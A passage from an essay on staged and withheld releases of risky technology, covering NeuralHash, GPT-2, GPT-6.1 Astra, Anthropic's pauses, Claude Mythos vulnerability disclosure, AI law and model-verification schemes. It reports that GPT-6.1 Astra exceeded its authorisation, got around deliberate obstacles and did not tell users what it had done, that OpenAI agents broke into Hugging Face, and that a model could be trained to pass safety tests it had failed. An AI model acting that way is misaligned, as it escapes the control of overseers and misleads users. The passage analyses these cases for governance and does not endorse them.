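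According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that this was a generic version of the program, that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret, and that it had two further protections: a second, private matching program on its servers and the check by its staff. 9to5Mac also pointed out that outsiders would need a copy of the list to create a false match, and they didn't have one. But anyone who possessed an illegal image on the list could work out its hash. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, complained that Apple had thought about the cryptography but not about how attackers would treat the system as a whole.

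On 3 September Apple postponed the system, saying it would spend the coming months collecting advice and making improvements. It gave no new date. It abandoned the plan 15 months later, in December 2022.

Child-safety groups had mostly supported Apple's plan to scan for images of child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such images in the United States, praised the plan, and one of its officials dismissed the critics as "the screeching voices of the minority". Britain's National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children was disappointed by the delay. In 2023 a new campaign group, the Heat Initiative, pressed Apple to bring the system back. Apple replied that scanning private files would give thieves new ways to attack users and could lead to much wider surveillance. In 2024 a woman whose abuse as a child had been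 photographed sued Apple for dropping the system.

By abandoning the plan, Apple avoided accusing innocent people and building a tool for censors, but it left some abuse undetected. Publishing the design first let Apple hear the objections before it reported anyone. However, it had no public criteria for the problem that worried critics most, and it explained its decision fully only after a campaign group demanded an answer.

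Later research strengthened the technical objections. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, looked for collisions between unaltered pictures. If NeuralHash spread pictures evenly over all its possible hashes, they would have needed about 2^48 (281 trillion) pictures to find one. With photographs of celebrities' faces, they needed about 65,000. For ordinary faces, NeuralHash resisted collisions no better than an ideal 31-bit hash. Apple reproduced all the results.

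Apple had put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. The threshold of about 30 matches could achieve that for some people but not for others. Suppose the list contains a million images, all of a user's photographs show faces, and false matches are independent. An innocent user with 10,000 photographs would expect about six false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would be about one in a trillion. With 30,000 photographs, she would expect about 17, and the chance would be roughly one in 300. For a parent with hundreds of similar pictures of one child, the chance might be even higher. Apple's other checks should catch most of these errors, but its staff would sometimes have to look at a family's private photographs to do so.

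A criterion is of little use until someone publishes a test that the software could fail. In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and the computer scientist Hany Farid agreed that software for detecting abuse images should misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion and recognise at least 99% of abuse images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA followed, and more than 150 organisations now use it. In 2023 the European Commission gave one in 50 billion as PhotoDNA's estimated error rate. In the same paper, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that estimate to a report by Farid that did not explain it, and they knew of no rigorous independent test. In their own tests, PhotoDNA failed to match between 18% and 24% of the nearly identical pictures it should have matched. They had no access to real abuse images, so the true rates may differ.

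NeuralHash is still on all of Apple's customers' phones despite the company's decision, and Apple has not said what it is for.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's paused releases

AI companies made similar decisions in 2026, with less published evidence. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model, as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off with "laziness". A model needs to persist through some obstacles to be useful, but if it never gives up, it may get around one that someone put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

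CBS News says OpenAI chose not to release the model, while Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay. OpenAI gave no date for reconsidering it, which makes it harder to tell which description is right. It also didn't say how often the model exceeded its authority, or what rate would have been acceptable. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI had made it. He added that OpenAI could train the model to pass the tests it had failed without fixing the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause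 harm.

Two months later Anthropic announced that it had paused general releases of new advanced models to give itself time to improve its safeguards. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. It is unclear exactly which models the pause covers, because Scripps News reports both the pause and that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones. A pause on general release also still allows controlled access, which Anthropic had used for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

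In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for the company's next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Some reports confuse the two decisions. For example, Nolan (2026) describes the six-week training delay in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* and then calls it a pause in the model's release.

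Delaying a model's pretraining also delays the risks of theft and internal use, which a finished model carries even while its release is on hold. But the company can make up some of the lost time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that Anthropic would do so, because its smaller experiments were continuing. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January, but he did not say how anyone would judge that.

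From 2023, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed that pledge, leaving itself free to continue if a competitor was close behind. Nine months later it paused anyway. This shows that a company can hold back without a promise, and any critics who expected Anthropic never to do so were wrong. But Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes without breaking its word. Amodei's essay says that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Because this condition depends on what the company believes, outsiders can't check it as they could have checked the old pledge.

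### Whether withholding serves the company

Some people suspect that such announcements are publicity, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that it is powerful. Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before its announcement. They closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

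That is weak evidence of a motive. Investors may have liked something else in the essay, and a company can profit from a decision it made for good reasons. Holding back also has commercial drawbacks. Amodei called the delays costly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his essay, in which he writes that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. TIME estimated that holding back the first Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

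Outsiders can't determine executives' motives, but they can ask for evidence that a company would be embarrassed to be caught inventing. If OpenAI published how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, and let an outside tester confirm the figure, the company's motives would matter much less. The developer of the reporting tool can offer similar evidence by publishing her criteria and the results that did not meet them.

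Critics also charge that talk of danger protects the companies already in the lead. Some in Silicon Valley see Amodei as someone who wants to slow AI down and "shut out the competition", according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). This is not a very convincing criticism of withholding, because a company that keeps its own product off the market gives its rivals an opening, as Anthropic did in 2022. It is a better criticism of rules that apply to every company. A company with hundreds of safety staff and lawyers can meet a testing requirement that would put a small competitor out of business, and Barez worries about large companies shaping such rules for their own benefit. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, though a small developer can also release something harmful.

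But without common rules, the companies face the unilateralist's curse, and commercial competition makes it worse. Each would prefer that all of them waited, but loses customers if it waits alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace its work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said companies must coordinate to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) doubts that an agreement is likely, because rivals, especially rival countries, seldom join an institution that would require them to share data and give up an advantage. CBS News reported that the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the warnings are "becoming a panic" and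 that companies should manage any risks themselves.

### What the law requires before release

California, New York and the EU have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none requires a developer to get an official's approval before releasing one. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. A developer can be fined for breaking its own plan, so its criteria have some legal force. But it can weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

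New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on similar duties. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them adversarially, and must assess and reduce any large-scale risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model, though an order can't remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and normally to send regulators a report before release.

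Governments can also intervene without published criteria. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require independent testing and to let agencies block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

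These rules for the largest models would not cover the reporting tool, which a volunteer could build on someone else's model. In the EU, data protection law would matter more. Before running the tool on its users' sessions, a company would almost certainly have to assess the risks to those users in writing. If it could not reduce a high risk, it would also have to consult the data protection authority before starting.

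## Releasing in stages and preparing for copies that cannot be recalled

A developer who decides to release her tool can still do so in stages. She should learn as much as possible before she publishes the code, because that is the one step she can't reverse.

### What each stage can teach

The reporting tool could go through four stages.

| Stage | Who uses the tool | What the developer can learn | What opens the next stage |
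|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Invited experts, on an isolated machine with invented users | Which attacks work | No serious flaw is open |
| Controlled access | Three companies under contract, whose reports go to the developer instead of the police | How real sessions differ from invented ones | No false report in 3,000 sessions, and the companies' checkers keep up with the queue |
| Hosted service | Any company with an account. A person checks each report before an authority gets it | Rare mistakes, and what the authority does with reports | Fewer than 10 false reports in 100,000 innocent sessions, and no successful forgery |
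| Public code | Anyone | What strangers build from it | There is no next stage and no way back |

Larger stages are more likely to reveal rare faults. By the rule for clean tests, 3,000 sessions give the developer a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one session in 1,000, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that affects one in 100,000. Running 100,000 hosted sessions raises her chance of seeing the rarer fault to 63%.

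At the first version's error rate of 0.1%, 100,000 innocent sessions would produce about 100 false reports. She shouldn't publish the code unless the hosted service produces fewer than 10 in that many sessions. She should also apply her stricter criterion of no mistakes in 333,000 test sessions. A tool that really meets that criterion will make at most about one false report in 100,000 sessions. If it makes five, her hosted users probably differ from the volunteers who supplied the test sessions, and she should find the cause of each mistake before continuing.

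Luck also affects the count. A tool that wrongly reports one innocent session in 10,000 would make an average of 10 false reports in 100,000 innocent sessions, but it would make fewer than 10 about 46% of the time. She could be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000 only if she saw four or fewer false reports.

She will learn very little from the hosted service about the poisoners that the tool misses. Only one session in 100,000 is a real case, so she can expect about one, and if the tool misses it she will probably never know. She still needs staged cases to measure how often the tool misses poisoners. A few months without apparent attacks are also weak evidence about attackers, who may be waiting for the code.

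Even so, hosting the tool first is worth a lot. In the worked example, the chance of a serious flaw after one clean review is about 7%, so publishing the code immediately is worth 10 − 0.07 × 40 = 7.2 units. Suppose the delay from a hosted stage loses 0.5 units, which is less than the delay from a review loses, because the hosted tool is already catching some poisoners. Suppose also that hosting exposes a serious flaw 80% of the time, and that the harm and repair then lose 5 units instead of 40. Hosting first is then worth 10 − 0.5 − 0.07 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40) = 8.66 units, compared with about 8.1 for a second review.

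That comparison leaves out who gets hurt. A flaw that reviewers find harms nobody, but by the time one shows up in the hosted service, an innocent clerk may already have been accused because of it. The developer shouldn't use her customers as a substitute for the second review.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam. It published a paper about the model on 14 February, along with a small version with 124 million parameters (the learned numbers). It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version on 20 August, and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November.

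Between releases, OpenAI gave larger versions to researchers at four institutions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last increase in size improved credibility much less than the one before. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered this too low to rely on the detector alone. It also looked for misuse of the versions already public and found no strong evidence of any.

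Meanwhile, other people were building their own copies. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made one and planned to publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could therefore download a rough equivalent for the last 75 days of OpenAI's delay.

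At the time, some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and obstructing science. GPT-2 now looks harmless. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model of the same size in 24 hours for $672. But OpenAI couldn't have known in February 2019 how people would use the model, and the delay did little damage beyond inconveniencing researchers. Given the value of waiting, a short delay was defensible even though the fear turned out to be exaggerated.

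The procedure's more lasting weakness was that OpenAI did not say in advance what result would make it stop. Nobody could tell whether it moved to each stage because of the evidence or because it had become more comfortable. It also didn't repeat the experiment for a long time, and published no other language model's weights until gpt-oss in 2025. Irene Solaiman, who led much of the work on the GPT-2 release, later described a range of release options between closed and open models, which other people's frameworks now use.

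### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic used controlled access to give defenders a head start. On 7 April it announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

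Anthropic said it did not plan to release this model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had an equally good model. Anthropic also scanned open-source software and reported flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

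On 22 May Anthropic published its first results for more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

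Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many already had too much work. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

The delays continued after the 90 days. In May, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, copied the totals for flaws of every severity from Anthropic's public dashboard. The table compares his figures, from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with those on the dashboard in November (Anthropic, 2026).

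| Flaws of every severity | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, the number of candidates had grown to 37,966. Maintainers had patched double the earlier share of reported flaws, but the number still waiting for a patch had roughly tripled. Some of these unpatched flaws may not be real, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check.

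When the project was almost five months old, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted its results in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found only 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

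Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the checked findings were real, because the company had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. But it had withdrawn 245 of 2,736 findings, or 9%, which doesn't contradict the claim. The mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard is harder to explain.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence. Anthropic's own update cites some evidence against him, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger, although publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help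 attackers.

Anthropic began releasing models of the same class in June, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. In May it had written that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. Neither that update nor the April announcement defined what would be strong enough, so outsiders had no standard by which to judge the release. In October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Those who qualify can use its most capable models with fewer requests blocked.

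### Whether defenders used the head start

Companies that could repair their own software used the time to fix far more flaws than usual. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Epoch AI found a sharp rise in the flaws published by 21 well-known organisations and attributed at least some of the rise to flaws becoming easier to find.

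Volunteer maintainers could not keep up with the reports Anthropic sent them. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. At three patches a day, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual time is probably shorter, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic doesn't hear about every repair. But users also have to install each patch, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many have.

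The head start was also short. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests the model scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but 54.4% against 78% at exploiting them. If those tests are fair, defenders had a little over four months before a model that anyone would soon be able to download was about as good at finding flaws. Tests of another open model, Kimi K3, were more reassuring. In July, US and UK government institutes tried it on 41 tasks, and it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

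A longer head start would have helped volunteers only if they also had more people to fix the flaws. At the launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits both to find flaws and to write patches, but the ratio of credits to donations suggests that Anthropic expected finding flaws to be the hard part. By May it acknowledged that verifying and repairing them was harder.

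The developer of the reporting tool should therefore decide whether to open the next stage based on how many repairs have been installed, rather than how many warnings she has sent. If publishing her code would show attackers how to fool the tool that 40 banks use, she should not only tell the company that makes it but also find out how many of the banks have installed the repair, and wait for the rest at least until the disclosure deadline.

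### Proving that the reviewed system is the released one

Staged release assumes that each stage uses the same system that people examined in the previous stage. Outsiders usually can't check this. A company can send reviewers one version and release another, by mistake or on purpose, and a hosted model can change overnight while keeping its name.

Part of the solution is a cryptographic hash, a short value that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash completely, unlike Apple's NeuralHash, which gave similar pictures the same hash. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or make a second file with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of version 1.4 when the review begins, anyone who later downloads version 1.4 can check whether their copy has the same hash.

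Anthropic already does this with the flaws it finds. It lists a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report, 7,349 of them by November, and reveals the details when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding, but not when it made the finding, because the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. The developer of the reporting tool can avoid this problem by asking each reviewer to record the hash on the day the review starts.

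Hashes give poor protection to short secrets. If she publishes the hash of her reporting threshold, a poisoner can hash every number from 1 to 100 and see which one matches. She can prevent this by appending a long random number to the threshold before hashing it, and revealing both later.

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a three-step scheme that extends this idea to AI models. Tang had been helping SpaceXAI publish the system that recommends posts to its users. Publishing the system's weights could have helped fraudsters, and it would not have proved which system was in use.

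First, the company includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's published name, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output. Users of a hosted model can't calculate its hash themselves, because the file is on the company's machines. But they can later repeat old requests on a copy that matches the hash and compare the answers. If a substitute model would answer 2% of requests differently, repeating 100 randomly chosen requests has an 87% chance of exposing it. Making the answers repeatable takes some engineering, because most hosted models vary their answers, and small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change an answer even when the random choices are the same.

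Second, the company runs its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it ran. The environment records the complete tests, so nobody can delete the unfavourable parts. The record could still mislead readers if the company practised elsewhere first. A developer whose tool has a 5% chance of a clean test could try it privately on 20 different sets of sessions. She would have a 64% chance of at least one clean result, and could then repeat only that test for the record. To prevent this, someone else should choose the sessions after she has published the hash.

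Third, an outside party holds a copy of the system in escrow until a condition set in advance is met. Tang's example is that public models are at least as capable as the system in every area of danger the company tracks, so releasing it would add little risk. The escrow agent then publishes the copy, and anyone can compare its hash with the deployed version's and repeat the recorded tests.

Until the copy is public, a company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that the model with the published hash gave a particular answer. Such proofs need far more computation than running the model, so they suit occasional checks better than everyday use.

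Open models trail closed ones by three to seven months, so the condition for opening a leading model's escrow could be met within a year. That is soon enough to embarrass a company that cheated, but too late for people the wrong version has already hurt. The escrow agent also becomes another target for thieves. For the reporting tool, opening the escrow would publish the code of an old version that some companies may still be using, so the developer should add a condition that nobody she knows of still depends on it.

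Tang's scheme shows only that two systems are the same and that a test took place. A badly designed tool would pass every check.

### Frameworks for open-weight release

Several groups have tried to set general rules for when a model's weights should become public. Özcan and colleagues proposed tiers of openness in 2025. Two companies that publish weights themselves followed in 2026. The American AI company Thinking Machines explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July, after releasing its Inkling models. In November, Z.ai and the research organisation Concordia AI published their framework, by Tse and colleagues.

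| Framework | What decides how open a model can be | Steps before public weights | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Risk, as measured by shared standards | Downloads for verified researchers; sandboxes where people can use a model without getting its weights | Where each tier begins |
| Thinking Machines | What the model can do without its safeguards, and how well the outside world is prepared | Access for defenders, retraining on the company's machines, weights for vetted researchers, monitored public use | What evidence justifies each step and what should halt it |
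| Tse and colleagues | A green, yellow or red rating | Vetted access, hosting or gradual release for yellow models; red models wait | Exact limits for open models |

All three allow a developer to withhold a model now and open it later. Tse and colleagues, who explain this most fully, weigh a model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the places where it might run against how much harm society can absorb. Better defences can therefore make an unchanged model safe to publish. But they want stricter limits on an open model than on a hosted one, because a single release reaches everyone from idle troublemakers to well-funded criminals, and a skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves.

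Thinking Machines adds a useful step that the other two do not develop, which is to let customers retrain a model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. This is riskier than letting customers only ask questions, because retraining can make a model more dangerous, but staff can still watch for misuse and cut off access. The reporting tool's developer could similarly let a hospital retrain the detector to stop flagging ordinary questions about drugs, without giving the hospital a copy.

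GLM-5.3 was an early test of such ideas. Z.ai gave selected security partners access and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Tse and colleagues cite the release as a good example in their framework. Neither judgement is independent, since Z.ai co-wrote the framework and Wagner commented on drafts.

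Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch the serious flaws that Mythos found. Z.ai's delay was also two weeks, so only flaws that its partners reported in the first few days had much chance of being patched before the weights became public. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before the safety work was complete. This suggests that the last stage would begin on a set date whether or not the work was done, although Tse and colleagues write that the company waited until its evaluations were finished.

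Neither company has said what result would have kept its weights private. Thinking Machines tested Inkling thoroughly, working with four outside organisations and testing a version retrained to obey harmful requests, and concluded that the model added little to the danger from existing open models. The company promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. Until companies publish such conditions, these frameworks mainly help a developer see which stages are available, and she has to set the thresholds herself.

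### What still works on copies

Once the code is public, the developer cannot return to an earlier stage of release, but she still has some influence over the copies. Most of the measures below have to be in place before she publishes.

| Measure | How it helps with the reporting tool | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | The tool sends nothing until someone names a human checker and measures the error rate | Anyone who edits the code can remove the requirement |
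| Expiry date | A version stops sending reports after a year unless its owner updates it | A fork can delete the date |
| Signed versions | Users can tell the developer's version from a tampered one | Users who don't check, a stolen key, and old versions that carry valid signatures |
| Update channel | A repair reaches connected copies in hours | Forks, disconnected machines, and owners who switch updates off |
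| Warnings to known users | Registered owners hear about a flaw directly | Owners who never registered, and those who ignore the message |
| Removal by hosting sites | New users find fewer copies of a faulty version | Private copies, and uploads under another name |
| Licence terms | A company with lawyers may avoid forbidden uses | People who don't fear a lawsuit |
| Checks by the receiving authority | The police can reject reports from a faulty version | Authorities that don't take part |

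Safe defaults protect people from carelessness, which is the reporting tool's main danger, but they won't stop a hostile employer. Tse and colleagues say much the same about filters published alongside a model. Anyone with the weights can easily switch them off, but they still prevent accidents and discourage people with little skill. An expiry date needs more care than the other defaults. A tool that stops silently will miss poisoners while its owner believes it is working, so it should warn the owner for weeks beforehand and show clearly when it has stopped.

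The developer signs a version with a private key that only she holds, and the user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who made the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. An attacker can therefore offer a victim version 1.0, with its known flaw and genuine signature, and the computer will accept it. To prevent this, the program that installs updates should refuse any version older than the one already installed.

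Updates reach more people if they are easy to install, which Anthropic recommends. It also suggests that developers pester users who still run versions with known flaws. But an automatic update channel lets its owner change what the tool does on every connected machine. Someone who stole the developer's signing key could make thousands of copies report innocent people on the same afternoon. The developer can reduce this danger by requiring a second person's signature on each update and by sending it to a few machines a day before the rest.

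Open weights are harder to update than code, because people build new models from them. A company that has retrained the detector on its own mail can't just install the developer's repair. It has to repeat the training on the new weights, and many companies won't bother. Researchers can sometimes work out which model another descends from, or hide a mark in the weights that survives some changes, so the developer could find some of the models that inherited a flaw. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can usually defeat these methods.

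Copies are easiest to find on hosting sites, but according to Casper and colleagues, sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break the sites' rules, partly because there are so many models. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Even when the restrictions remain attached, they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people in China had used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence forbade.

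The authorities that receive reports can offer better protection, because a false report does most of its damage when somebody acts on it. Before publishing the code, the developer could agree with a police force that the force will accept automated reports only through a special address, and only with a certificate that identifies the company and the version of the tool. If version 1.0 turns out to accept forged files as genuine, the police can cancel its certificates that day. Their system will then reject reports from every copy of that version, including copies whose owners don't know about the flaw. A copy can still send ordinary e-mail to another police address, so officers need to know to give little weight to automated reports without a certificate. The police also have to keep the list of certificates up to date after the developer has moved on, so the agreement should name the person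 who will do it.
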